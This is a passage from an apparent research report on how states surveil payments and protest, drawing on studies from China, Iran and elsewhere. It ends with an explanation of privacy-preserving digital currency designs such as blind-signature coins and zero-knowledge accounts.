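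The Golden Shield included something close to payment surveillance. A local official in Sichuan told Xu that when a petitioner on the police's list booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The software only had to match names on bookings with names on the list.

By 2005, about 40 of China's prefectures, the level of government above the county, had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield, and about 280 had not. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if security spending had risen by 30% in the early group and 20% in the other, Xu would attribute the extra ten points to the project. This assumes that spending would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both groups. In Xu's data, it had moved roughly in parallel before 2005.

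Counties with the Golden Shield system spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts. A second method, which adjusts for each county's spending the year before, gave an increase of 3.6%. Xu treats these as the upper and lower limits of the true effect. The central government paid for most of the system, so the increase was not just the cost of the equipment. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase.

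In the second phase, the police installed street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Each of these counties then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties did. The average was only 0.13, so the cameras were associated with nearly twice as many prisoners, or about 60 more a year across all the pilot counties.

Public services grew more slowly in counties that introduced surveillance. After the first phase, spending on welfare and agriculture lagged behind that in other counties. The shortfall was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so Xu argues that local governments did more than move money from one budget to the other. After the second phase, pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but numbers of school pupils and welfare centres did not change noticeably. Xu also counts lower harvests of grain, oil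 crops and cotton as evidence of reduced public investment. This is less convincing, because building over farmland could lead a county both to install cameras and to grow less grain.

By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the rest. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. The other counties may also have installed their own cameras by then.

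Xu's results are good evidence that surveillance changes how local officials govern. They cannot show whether surveillance keeps the Communist Party in power, because a Chinese county government cannot fall separately from the national regime.

### Facial recognition and local unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied AI specifically in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. Police and other security agencies signed 28,023 of the contracts with these companies.

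Local unrest led the police to buy more software, mostly in the following three months. To check that something else, such as economic growth, had not caused both, Beraja and colleagues predicted unrest from the weather alone. Weather affects whether people protest but presumably has little direct effect on which software the police buy. The predicted unrest also led to more purchases.

To test whether the software worked, they used the weather again, measuring how much unrest followed when conditions favoured protest. A simple comparison of cities could have been misleading. Unrest was the reason for buying facial recognition, so the cities with the most of it might have appeared to have the most unrest. Weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect,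 so the result does not simply reflect richer or more modern cities.

Police departments that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer people and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This supports the idea that AI lets rulers rely on fewer officers, although Chinese neighbourhoods still have grid workers.

The suppliers benefited too. Two years after its first contract with police in an area of high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Many were for commercial customers. Such a contract also made the company three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest creates demand for AI, AI suppresses unrest, and the industry grows.

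One weakness is that the unrest data come from news reports. If officials who buy more surveillance equipment also get better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest would appear to fall even if there were just as many protests. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that their counts closely match those from sources such as Radio Free Asia.

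Carrozza and colleagues note that recorded protests in China have kept rising. This could happen even if facial recognition reduces the number of protests that a given grievance causes, because unpaid wages and land seizures may be creating more grievances. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

### Chinese equipment in other countries

Chinese companies have also sold surveillance technology abroad. The telecommunications company Huawei carried out 153 known projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. To estimate how these projects affected digital repression, political scientists used countries without Huawei projects to predict how repression in each recipient country would have developed without the projects. They then compared the prediction with what happened.

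In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring all rose after the projects, by 20–25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that gap. The projects had no clear effect in democracies on average, but democracies with weak courts, media and civil society were more likely to shut down the internet or monitor social media.

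These results depend on expert ratings, and an expert who knows a government has bought Huawei equipment might assume the government spies more. Other Chinese aid did not raise the ratings, which makes this bias less likely. More importantly, the researchers did not test whether the governments that bought the equipment survived longer. Most of the money also went to general communications networks, so the results cannot distinguish the effects of camera systems from those of better phone service.

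Some exported systems do include payments. ZTE, another Chinese company, helped Venezuela build an identity card called the "fatherland card" and developed its mobile payment app. The card's database includes information about the holder's finances. It is unclear how much this has helped the government identify opponents.

Carrozza and colleagues, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argue that AI may matter most in countries that are becoming autocratic. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees and local police before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy cameras and databases as a package. They also think surveillance may weaken an established regime. People who know that officials are watching them may lose trust in those officials, and research links low trust to more protest.

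The Huawei evidence only partly supports this argument. The effects were strongest in countries that were already autocratic, although the results for weak democracies suggest that PRIO's concern is reasonable. The point about trust is plausible, but trust may matter less where people are too frightened to protest.

### Iran in January 2026

Iran scores high on Frantz and colleagues' index of digital repression, yet its government faced protests in every year they studied. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women breaking the headscarf rules. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, many women kept breaking the rules.

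In January 2026 protests spread to all 31 of Iran's provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions took part, and call the protests the largest since the 1979 revolution. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) puts the number at tens of thousands and says the protesters blamed the government for an economic collapse. Ilves (2026) writes in *بعد ستة أشهر* ("Six Months Later"), a newsletter from the broadcaster Alhurra, that security forces killed thousands of people over two days. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the toll may have exceeded 30,000.

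Surveillance did not prevent the uprising, and Iran's government survived it because its forces were willing to shoot. The government also survived the Israeli and US airstrikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, and the months of attacks that followed.

The police have continued to hunt for protesters. By September they had arrested 6,000 people over the January protests, according to the police chief (quoted in Anadolu Agency, *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests*, 2026). Courts have sentenced at least 121 of those arrested to death, according to a rights group (cited in Rad, *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount*, 2026).

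Reuters describes a student jailed by police for filming the protests, and a young woman in Istanbul whose Instagram posts led intelligence officers to threaten her mother with arrest. Many Iranians told Reuters that people who might otherwise protest are now too afraid. Digital traces probably helped the police find some of their targets, but executions and televised forced confessions seem a more obvious source of that fear.

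Iran will probably count in a future dataset as a digitally repressive regime that survived 2026. That would strengthen the correlation between digital repression and long rule, even though killing explains Iran's survival better. The surveillance may still have helped the government. Nobody knows how many smaller protests it stopped before January, or how many protesters the police would have missed without it. But Iran is a poor example of AI removing a government's need for violence.

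### How to measure the effect of payment data

None of these researchers measured whether the police could see people's payments. A study that isolated the effect would need two dates for each district. On the first, the police would gain access to everyone's payment records but could search them only by name, recipient, place or time. On the second, they would also receive a classifier that searches the records for unknown suspects. Researchers could then estimate

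arrests = district average + year average + aR + mM,

where R is 1 once the police have the records and 0 before, and M is 1 once they also have the classifier. The number a measures what the records add with ordinary searches, and m measures what AI adds to that. If the police arrested 10 protest organisers per million people each year without the records, 16 with them and 18 with the classifier as well, a would be 6 and m would be 2. AI would account for a quarter of the gain.

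The order in which districts received the tools would have to be unrelated to unrest. A government could arrange this by choosing the first districts at random, but it would have little reason to publish the results. Outsiders might follow Beraja and colleagues and search government contracts, separating those for software that analyses bank transactions from those that only connect the police to the banks. Such a study would be difficult in China, because the 2022 fraud law requiring quick account searches took effect everywhere at once, leaving no districts for comparison.

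The effect might also be too small to detect. Suppose a classifier raised the number of political prisoners by 10%, and researchers followed 660 counties with it and 660 without it for five years. At the average rate in Xu's data, they would count about 470 prisoners in the counties with the classifier and 430 in the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven, and more often if arrests came in waves.

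Counting arrests would not show whether classifiers help police find organisers, since police with a classifier might arrest more innocent people. Researchers would need to know how officers found each person and whether that person had organised anything. Some Russian court files describe how investigators traced a donor from a merchant ID, and similar files from a country where police use classifiers would show which arrests began with a classifier.

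## How people respond when they think payments are watched

A government may not need to arrest many people if everyone else believes that the police would catch them too. Surveillance could frighten someone out of donating, but it could also make them angry or lead them to pay in cash. Researchers have mostly studied these reactions with survey experiments, in which they give randomly assigned groups different texts, ask everyone the same questions, and attribute differences in the answers to the texts.

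### What Chinese respondents object to

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran the same experiment on two groups of Chinese internet users, 2,133 in all, in spring 2023. Everyone read that digital technology helps to catch criminals and control Covid. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor citizens' daily lives, some that the state uses it to suppress dissent, and some read both. The text about dissent mentioned health codes that stopped people from withdrawing money from banks, as in Henan. Respondents then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

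| Kind of surveillance | Average support | Fall after reading about both uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking phones' locations | 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing what people do on their phones | 2.2 | 12.6% |

Only the last item involves spending. It covers purchases on the shopping site Taobao, along with WeChat conversations, "likes" on video apps and searches on Baidu. Respondents may have objected to the state reading their messages and cared much less about their shopping. The "resistance" in the title is also mild. The 12.6% fall is about a quarter of the distance between "support" and "oppose", and the experiment didn't require anyone to resist.

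Some people probably hid their views. To adjust for this, Chen and Zhan measured how much more often each person answered "don't know" or "hard to say" to political questions than to neutral ones. The adjustment hardly changed the results, but it detects only people who dodge questions, not those who answer falsely. About half of the people who began the questionnaire did not finish it, and the most suspicious may have been among them.

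*Knowing Is Disturbing* describes a mid-2023 experiment that used a fictional character to guard against self-censorship. It showed 4,507 people in China a story about Xiao Zhang, whose daily life resembled their own. In some versions the government monitored Xiao Zhang's personal devices, and in others it monitored everyone in public places. Some versions added censorship. Respondents said how they would feel in Xiao Zhang's position, and what they thought of the government's digital policies in the story and in real life.

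Surveillance made people feel somewhat more negative, but it mainly reduced positive feelings such as happiness and security. The loss of positive feelings accounted for 40–80% of the worsening in attitudes, and the rise in negative feelings for only 3–10%. Reactions were stronger when the government was watching Xiao Zhang in particular.

Respondents rated real policies 4.9% more favourably than the fictional ones, and most versions of the story had no clear effect on their opinion of real policies. The researchers suggest that people were either censoring themselves or had found ways to justify a system they live with. The difference matters to a government because someone who hides a grievance might act on it when the risk falls, whereas someone who has come to accept surveillance probably won't.

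The researchers also held 50 interviews in ten Chinese cities. Several people hardly noticed street cameras, but others were shocked or disgusted to learn that somebody was monitoring private WeChat chats. Reactions to payment surveillance might be similarly divided. Few people may care that a clearing house holds billions of records, but a friend's arrest over a transfer would be hard to ignore.

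### Machines and informers

Chinese respondents dislike phone monitoring more than cameras, but they may dislike human informers even more. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu tested this on 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019. The students read about a university that moved people into a worse dormitory without refunding the difference in price. Some residents planned to petition the education ministry, and those who took part risked interrogation and a mark on their record. In one version the university used student informers, in another it monitored students online, and in a third it did not know who was taking part.

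Informers reduced students' trust in their fellow residents by 23% and their approval of the university by 26%. Online monitoring reduced trust by 10% and had no clear effect on approval, but it deterred protest at least as well as informers did. Students who read about online monitoring were 0.28 points less willing to sign the petition, on a four-point scale with an average of 2.3.

Surveillance also made students expect fewer others to protest. On average, they thought about 44% of residents would join the petition. Online monitoring lowered that estimate by about 16 percentage points, and informers lowered it by about 18. Xu's analysis suggests that this drop, more than any loss of trust, explains why students became less willing to protest. Payment surveillance could work the same way, since a donor who expects few others to give may see little point in taking the risk.

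Xu used paper questionnaires because people might censor themselves in an online survey about online surveillance. Asking about a university instead of the government also made it safer to answer honestly, but it makes the results harder to apply to national politics. Xu therefore looked at a real event, the August 2015 explosions at the port of Tianjin, which killed 173 people. The censorship rate on Weibo rose about tenfold afterward. A national survey was under way at the time, so Xu compared internet users who answered just before the explosions with those who answered just after.

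People who answered afterwards were less likely to believe that the law protected public criticism of the government, and more likely to expect officials to obstruct petitions. Self-censorship probably did not cause this, because a frightened person would be more inclined to say that the law protects critics. The disaster itself could have made people more cynical, and Xu accepts that it lowered their general approval of the government. However, the changes were larger in provinces with more surveillance equipment, which supports Xu's explanation.

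### Donors who know that others can look

Research on donations is closer to the question of payments, although most of it concerns the United States, where the law makes many political donations public. *Campaign finance laws that make small donations public may lead to fewer* (La Raja, 2015) describes an experiment that asked Americans how much they would give to a candidate who shared their views. Some also read that donors' names would appear on the internet. Among people whose views differed greatly from those of the people around them, the share willing to give fell by 51% if disclosure began at $1, and by 38% if it began at $100.

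Other respondents kept their donations small enough to stay private. When disclosure began at $50, the average donation fell from $80 to $32, and many people gave exactly $50 or $25. Money launderers split their transfers for the same reason. The respondents had little reason to lie about their politics, but they also weren't spending any money.

Perez-Truglia and Cruces (2017), in *Partisan Interactions*, avoided that problem by tracking real donations. During the 2012 presidential campaign, they wrote to about 92,000 people who had already donated. Some of the letters explained how anyone could look up donors on a government website. Half of these said that the recipient's household was the only one in the area to receive the letter, and the other half said that other households had received it too. Any difference between the two groups' later donations should come from the belief that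 neighbours might look.

In areas where 75% of people supported one party, the belief that neighbours might look at their donations led supporters of the other party to give 41% less and supporters of the majority party to give 15% more. A ruler who watches payments may therefore underestimate support for the opposition, because people who fear being seen with it give less, and overestimate support for approved causes, because others give more to them.

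Yet changes in disclosure law seem to have had little effect. *In the Shadows of Sunlight* analysed donations in US state elections between 2000 and 2008 and found that, on average, less than one donor per candidate was likely to stop giving when donations became more visible. Small donors and people with unusual views were no more likely to stop than others. One possible explanation is that few people notice a new law, whereas a letter saying that their neighbours know how to search the records is harder to overlook. Perez-Truglia and Cruces found that 40% of the donors they surveyed thought most of their neighbours believed the records were confidential.

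Candidates seem to expect publicity to frighten donors. Carpenter, Primo and colleagues planned an experiment in which candidates for the US Congress in 2012 would tell potential donors that their details would appear online. The experiment never took place because the candidates feared the effect.

A Russian who gives to Navalny's foundation risks prison, while American donors mostly risk an argument with a neighbour, or at worst a boycott or threats. Thinking that payments are watched would therefore probably deter more people in Russia. That effect is hard to measure even there. Visa and Mastercard had suspended operations in Russia before almost all the prosecutions, so a later fall in donations would not show how many people were frightened.

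### Privacy and digital currencies

People also say that privacy affects how they want to pay. Respondents to a European Central Bank consultation wanted privacy more than any other feature in a digital euro, according to *Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2026). In a 2023 Bank of Canada survey, 79% of participants strongly disagreed that they trusted the government to issue a secure digital dollar. Open surveys like these attract people with strong opinions, so the results probably overstate public concern. *Consumer preferences for a digital euro* (2025) noted in November 2025 that robust, representative evidence of demand was still missing.

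*Central Bank Digital Currency and Privacy* (2023) gives better evidence, from a randomised experiment on a nationally representative sample of more than 3,500 people in South Korea. Stronger privacy protection, and information about its benefits, each made people more willing to use a central bank digital currency (CBDC). Willingness rose by up to 60% for purchases people would rather keep private. People might therefore use a government's CBDC for groceries but avoid it for sensitive purchases.

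Some people may refuse to use a digital currency altogether. *CBDC Stress Test in a Dual-Currency Setting* (2025) examines who in Romania would adopt a digital version of the national currency. It predicts that people who care most about privacy would stay with cash, since they are also the least likely to believe a government's promises. Privacy mattered slightly less for adoption than general trust and digital skills.

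Self-censorship is a smaller problem here than in the Chinese experiments because respondents in Canada, Korea and Romania had little to fear from answering honestly. The greater problem is that they were judging a product they had never used. *Predicting the payment preference for CBDC* (2025) had Koreans choose between hypothetical ways to pay because there were no real usage data.

### Moving to cash, cryptocurrency and foreign cards

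Protesters sometimes change how they pay. In June 2019 demonstrators in Hong Kong queued at metro machines to buy single tickets with cash, because their usual Octopus cards record journeys. Nigeria's Feminist Coalition switched to Bitcoin, some Russians donated with foreign bank cards, and some Indonesians withdrew their savings from the bank that had locked a protest organiser's account.

People took some trouble or risk to do these things, so their actions are stronger evidence of avoidance than survey answers. But they do not show how many supporters switched to another way of giving and how many stopped. People who think the police are watching their payments also need an alternative that works. They can buy a train ticket or leaflets with cash, but cash is hard to send to an exiled organisation. Bitcoin can be sent across borders, but its transactions are public, and a company that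 checks identity documents before selling it will have a record of the buyer's name.

Convenience also outweighs many people's objections. Chen and Zhan's respondents leaned towards opposing the analysis of phone use, but people in China still pay for most things by phone, and life would be harder without the apps. So dislike of surveillance does not reliably predict whether people will avoid it.

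Survey answers can mislead about protest too. A student who ticks "willing" in a dining hall risks nothing, and might stay at home if the police were at the gate. Someone who said no might still join a crowd that had already formed. If willingness depends on how many others people expect to take part, as Xu's results suggest, it can change within hours. A survey taken in October 2022 might well have failed to predict the blank-paper protests of late November.

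### The panopticon bluff

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments benefit from exaggerating what AI can do. People who believe that an algorithm monitors everything will censor themselves, even when the police have neither the software nor the staff to catch them. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century, in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. Inmates never knew when the guard was looking, so they would have to behave as if he always was. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the bluff is fragile, because people may lose their fear once they see the system fail.

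China advertises its surveillance. *Reassurance and pride* (2026) analyses 8,096 Weibo posts by government and state-media accounts about two national camera networks, Skynet and Sharp Eyes. In Xu's experiment, nobody was monitoring the students, but a few sentences lowered their expectations of one another, which supports the idea that belief in surveillance alone can deter people.

Evidence from street cameras gives less support to the idea that being watched deters people. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to map China's cameras and compared the map with 136,330 protests. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protests within 200 metres and may have pushed some of them a little further away, but they had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Cities with more capacity for facial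 recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest. The paper attributes this to police identifying organisers early, which would mean that the ability to find people matters more than visible cameras. Fear may still explain part of the difference, because people also hear about facial recognition.

The deterrent effect of new surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, used two pilot surveillance projects in China that coincided with national surveys. They found that new surveillance made people considerably more compliant in everyday matters, as they watched their own behaviour and one another's. The effect then faded, and increasing the surveillance did not bring back the first surge. Chen and Zhan think people got used to the surveillance and revised their estimate of the risk of disobeying. Another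 possibility is that new surveillance made people more careful about what they told interviewers, and that this caution faded instead.

If Chen and Zhan are right, a state's bluff about how closely it watches payments can weaken without any dramatic failure. People learn whether everyday rules are enforced by breaking them and seeing what happens. But few would test a ban on funding "extremists" this way, when one mistake could mean years in prison.

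Anastasopoulos and Lian's own examples of failure, the red health codes in Henan and the cameras that failed to enforce Iran's headscarf rules, are less convincing. Officials abused their power with the red codes, but they showed that they could single out a group of depositors and restrict their movements. Anyone who learned of this had little reason to think the system weak, even if they had good reason to resent it. Iranian women who went without a headscarf may have believed that the cameras worked and accepted the risk.

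Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite research on "algorithm aversion", which finds that people defer less to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. That finding applies best to people who can choose whether to follow a program's advice, and a bank customer has no such choice about a police search.

A bluff about payment surveillance may last especially long because the surveillance's failures are hard to see. Thousands of people witness it when cameras fail to stop a march, but a Russian who gave to Navalny's foundation in 2021 and has heard nothing since cannot tell whether investigators missed the payment or have not yet reached it. Public trials of other donors keep the threat credible, although only a small share of donors have been tried.

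If Russian banks began halting payments because customers' names resembled names on the extremist list, those customers would learn that the matching was unreliable. They might complain or move their savings into cash. They might also become more careful about any payment that could look suspicious, because they would know that innocent people can have their payments frozen.

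## How privacy-preserving digital currencies hide payments

Russian prosecutors could charge people over donations from years earlier because banks had kept a record of who paid whom. Some designs for digital money never create that record. Central banks have tested a few of these designs for central bank digital currencies (CBDCs), and a Swiss company already uses one for payments in francs.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (Nardelli, De Sclavis and Iezzi, 2025) repeats a distinction between soft privacy, which depends on rules about who may look at the data, and hard privacy, which depends on cryptography. China's managed anonymity is soft, because the police can get a user's name by asking two companies. A government that writes the access rules can also change them, so soft privacy is weakest under authoritarian governments, where people most need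 protection.

Even hard privacy may hide the wrong information. The prosecutions and account freezes in Russia, Canada and Hong Kong suggest four tests of any design: whether a government could list everyone who gave money to a group, profile one person's spending, stop a person from paying, or stop a person or group from being paid.

### Coins that the central bank signs without seeing

In 1982 the cryptographer David Chaum proposed a digital version of cash. Each coin is a number that carries the central bank's digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can calculate but anyone can check with the matching public key. If the bank saw the number while signing it, it could recognise the coin later and work out who had spent it. Chaum's solution was the blind signature, which lets the bank sign the number without seeing it. BIS's *Project Tourbillon* (2023) compares this to a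 notary embossing a sealed envelope, so that the stamp marks the document inside but the notary never reads it.

Chaum, Grothoff and Moser (2021), in *How to Issue a Central Bank Digital Currency*, set out the mathematics using RSA, a common signature method. The central bank picks two prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get n. It publishes n and a number e. It keeps secret a number d, chosen so that d × e leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Its signature on a coin f is

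s = fᵈ mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can check the signature, because sᵉ mod n gives f again.

To blind the coin, the customer's phone picks a random number b and sends the bank f′ = f × bᵉ mod n. The bank signs f′ instead of f. The resulting signature is fᵈ × b mod n, so the phone divides by b to get a valid signature on f.

Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but the method also works with small numbers. Let p be 3 and q be 11, so n is 33, and let e be 3 and d be 7.

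1. **Withdrawal.** A customer logs in to her bank and asks for a coin. Her phone picks the coin 5 and the blinding number 2.
2. **Blinding.** The phone calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends 7.
3. **Signing.** The bank takes the coin's value from her account and passes the 7 to the central bank, which calculates 7⁷ = 823,543. The remainder is 28, and the central bank returns it.
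4. **Unblinding.** The phone divides 28 by 2 to get 14.
5. **Spending.** The customer pays a shop with the coin 5 and the signature 14. The shop's bank forwards them to the central bank.
6. **Checking.** The central bank calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature is genuine. It then looks for 5 on its list of spent coins. If the number isn't there, the central bank adds it and credits the shop's bank.

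The central bank saw 7 and 28 at the withdrawal, and 5 and 14 at the payment. It can't match them, because any coin could have produced the 7. For example, the coin 13 with the blinding number 4 gives 13 × 4³ = 832, which also leaves a remainder of 7. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the information needed to match them never left the phone. Chaum and colleagues note that this protection holds even against a quantum computer.

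In the full design, each coin is a separate key, which the customer uses to sign the purchase contract. The central bank has a different signing key for each coin value.

### Why the payee stays visible

A digital coin is a number that anyone can copy, so a shop can't be sure that the customer hasn't already spent it elsewhere. To check, the shop has to send the coin to the central bank at once, through a bank where the shop has an account in its own name. This identifies whoever receives the money. BIS calls this arrangement payer anonymity.

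Two people could avoid the check by passing a coin directly, but then both would have a copy, and whoever spent it first would get the money. Giving change could create a less obvious way to avoid the check. A customer who spends €7 from a €10 coin needs €3 in new coins that nobody can link to the old one. If the new coins could go to anybody, a shop could take its payment as "change" and keep the sale off its bank records.

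GNU Taler, the free software that implements this design, closes the gap with a spot check. The phone prepares several versions of its request for change, each derived from the old coin, and the central bank inspects all but one. With three versions, a cheat succeeds one time in three and otherwise loses the change, so the expected loss is two-thirds of the change. Chaum and colleagues designed this to catch tax evaders, but it would also catch a banned organisation.

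### How fast the coins work

For Project Tourbillon, BIS built a prototype with phone apps, a central bank and four fictional commercial banks. It tested two versions of the coins with data based on Swiss retail payments. In eCash 1.0, the central bank keeps a list of spent coins, as in the example above. A thief who stole the central bank's signing key could forge coins, and the bank might not notice.

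The other version follows Chaum and Moser's *eCash 2.0* (2022). The central bank lists each coin when issuing it and crosses it off when somebody spends it, so the bank soon detects forged coins. Listing a coin at withdrawal could reveal its owner, so the phones send coins through a mix network, in which five computers take turns shuffling each batch. If at least one computer keeps its shuffle secret, nobody can trace a coin back through the batch.

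eCash 1.0 handled up to 2,452 payments a second and eCash 2.0 up to 2,269. A payment took about one second from start to finish. BIS also tried signatures that a quantum computer could not forge, and the rates fell to 11 and 20 payments a second.

China's clearing house for payment apps handles about 40,000 payments a second on average, roughly 17 times as many as Tourbillon. The gap is probably not a lasting obstacle. *Taler as a synthetic Central Bank Digital Currency* (Grothoff, Gütschow and Seehausen, 2026) reports that GNU Taler has handled more than 25,000 payments a second on a single server. Grothoff is one of Taler's developers. The central bank can check each coin separately, so it can add servers as payments grow. The Swiss company that runs Taler backs its coins with money in a bank account, so they aren't a CBDC, but the cryptography is the same.

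### What a government could still do

If Navalny's supporters had donated with such coins, investigators with the foundation's merchant ID could have found the date and amount of every donation but not the donors' names. Profiling would fail too, because a customer's bank would see only withdrawals, much as it does when someone uses a cash machine.

The government can still easily freeze the payee, because a coin is worthless to a group that can't redeem it, and the banks that redeem coins need a government licence. A banned movement would have to rely on foreign money or have someone else collect for it. Payer anonymity is most useful to people who give to a legal group that the government later bans, as happened in Belarus, because there would be no record of the donors.

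The government can block a protester's bank account to stop new withdrawals. But the coins already on the protester's phone still work, because the central bank can't tell whose they are.

That protection lasts only until the coins expire. Chaum and colleagues give coins an expiry date, by which holders must swap them for new ones, partly so that the list of spent coins doesn't grow forever. They suggest that a regulator could limit how much each customer swaps. To enforce that limit, the bank would need customers to identify themselves, and it could then refuse anyone on a blacklist.

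The central bank can also cancel every coin it signed with a particular key. This is meant for emergencies such as a stolen key. Customers' phones then claim refunds for unspent coins. Taler sends the money back to customers' bank accounts, where a government could freeze it. But cancelling a key would disrupt everyone who held those coins, so a government would probably not do it just to freeze a few protesters' money.

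### Private accounts with built-in limits

Coins hide only the payer. Hiding the payee as well worries regulators, who want to limit how much money criminals can move secretly. Designs based on zero-knowledge proofs are meant to address this concern by enforcing limits on payments that nobody can see. Nardelli and his colleagues explain that a zero-knowledge proof proves a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a customer could show that an account holds less than €3,000 without revealing the balance.

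*Platypus* (2021) applied the idea to accounts. Each customer's phone keeps the customer's account record, instead of the central bank keeping a list of balances. The central bank signs each record without being able to read it. *PayOff* (2024) describes how a payment works in such accounts. Suppose Anna has €9 and pays Ben €4.

1. Anna's phone writes a new record with a balance of €5, and Ben's phone writes one with €4 more than before.
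2. Each phone produces a zero-knowledge proof. It shows that the central bank signed the old record, that the new balance differs from the old one by exactly the amount of the payment, and that it is within the limits.
3. Each phone reveals the random serial number of its old record, but not the balance.
4. The central bank checks the proofs and makes sure that nobody has used either serial number before. This stops Anna from going back to the record that said €9.
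5. The central bank signs the two new records, which have new serial numbers.

Because the serial numbers never recur, the central bank can't connect Anna's payment to her previous one or her next one.

The phones can prove things about hidden amounts by using commitments. A commitment locks in a number without showing it. The most common kind turns an amount v and a random number r into

c = gᵛ × hʳ mod p,

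where g, h and p are public. To see how it works with small numbers, let g be 2, h be 3 and p be 23. Anna's old balance of 9, with a random number of 4, gives the commitment 3. The payment of 4, with a random number of 1, gives 2. Her new balance of 5, with a random number of 3, gives 13. Multiplying the last two gives 26, which leaves a remainder of 3 after dividing by 23, the same as the commitment to the old balance. Anyone can check that the money adds up without learning the 9, the 4 or the 5.

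With these small numbers, amounts wrap around at 11, so a balance of −2 looks the same as a balance of 9, and Anna could pay out €11 and her balance would look unchanged. Her phone must therefore also prove that the new balance is at least zero. The same proof can show that the balance is below a maximum, so holding limits are easy to add. In the full protocol, the phone does all this inside the zero-knowledge proof, because showing the old commitment would link one payment to the next.

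*Designing a Central Bank Digital Currency with Support for Cash-like Privacy* (Gross, Sedlmeir and colleagues, 2022) describes a currency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to limit balances, single transfers and total spending over a period, without showing any transfer to a third party. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, suggests keeping payments fully private for anyone who spends less than a set total, such as $10,000 a month. But these limits work only if each person has one account. Someone with 20 accounts would have 20 allowances, so the bank must still check customers' identity when they open an account.

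### Who could lift the anonymity

Most governments would want a digital currency that lets them identify a suspect. *PEReDi* (2022) describes one run by several institutions, which can trace a suspect's payments only if enough of them cooperate. Designs of this kind usually store encrypted details with each payment and split the decryption key among the institutions.

One way to split a key is to hide it in a straight line. Suppose the key is 5, and the line starts at 5 and rises by 2 with each step. The central bank gets the line's height after one step, 7. An audit office gets 9, and a commercial bank gets 11. Any two of them can draw the line and find where it starts, but a single point fits endlessly many lines. (In practice, the institutions can decrypt a message together without ever rebuilding the key.)

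PEReDi's designers proved that its protections hold if an attacker controls no more than a limited minority of the institutions. That guarantee could be valuable where the institutions are independent of one another. In an authoritarian state, the same ruler may appoint the heads of the central bank, the audit office and the largest commercial banks, and one order would give the police all the parts of the key they needed. Splitting the key between countries would be safer. Senn, Judmayer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematization of Knowledge* that national central banks might jointly run a system in the eurozone, though not all of them are entirely free of political influence.

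Some designs let a single party identify payers. In *Offline Digital Euro* (2024), a prototype for electronic cash, a trusted party can identify people who spend the same coin twice. The paper acknowledges that this party, if malicious, could also trace honest payments, and suggests redesigning the proofs so that an identity is revealed only when two payments use the same coin.

With or without a key, the zero-knowledge rules could work against users. A system that makes phones prove that a balance is below €3,000 could also make them prove that the owner isn't on a list of extremists. Senn and colleagues mention lists of blocked users among the rules a payment system can enforce. A government could then freeze a person's money without seeing any payments. Strong privacy doesn't prevent this, because whoever runs the system decides which rules are in the software.

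Evidence about how fast these designs process payments is limited. Senn and colleagues compared 36 designs using speeds from the original papers, but warned that the tests used different hardware and the speeds are only a rough guide. PayOff's designers reported more than 100,000 payments a second, while Platypus's designers reported fewer than 1,000. Nobody had built PEReDi. None of the 36 designs had a security proof that a computer could check, so errors in the proofs may have gone unnoticed.

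### Code names on a central ledger

The simplest way to add privacy is pseudonymisation. The central ledger lists payments between code numbers instead of names, and the banks keep the table that connects each code to a customer. Tang and Si's survey *Central Bank Digital Currencies* describes a version in which the codes keep changing, but the customer's institution and the regulator can still match them to a name.

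Recording payments under codes, with the matching names held by banks, protects people from a hacker who steals the ledger or a curious official at the central bank, but it hardly slows the police. To list a group's donors, the police look up every code that paid the group and then ask the banks for the names. Russian investigators followed almost the same steps with a merchant ID. Banks can also still freeze any customer, whether payer or payee.

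Pseudonymised records are also good enough for machine learning, as the coded identities in Project Hertha showed. A classifier can give code 48213 a high score without data showing that the code belongs to Anna, and the police would have to unmask only the codes it flagged. If the codes change with every payment, the classifier has less data on each person, unless the banks first link that person's codes.

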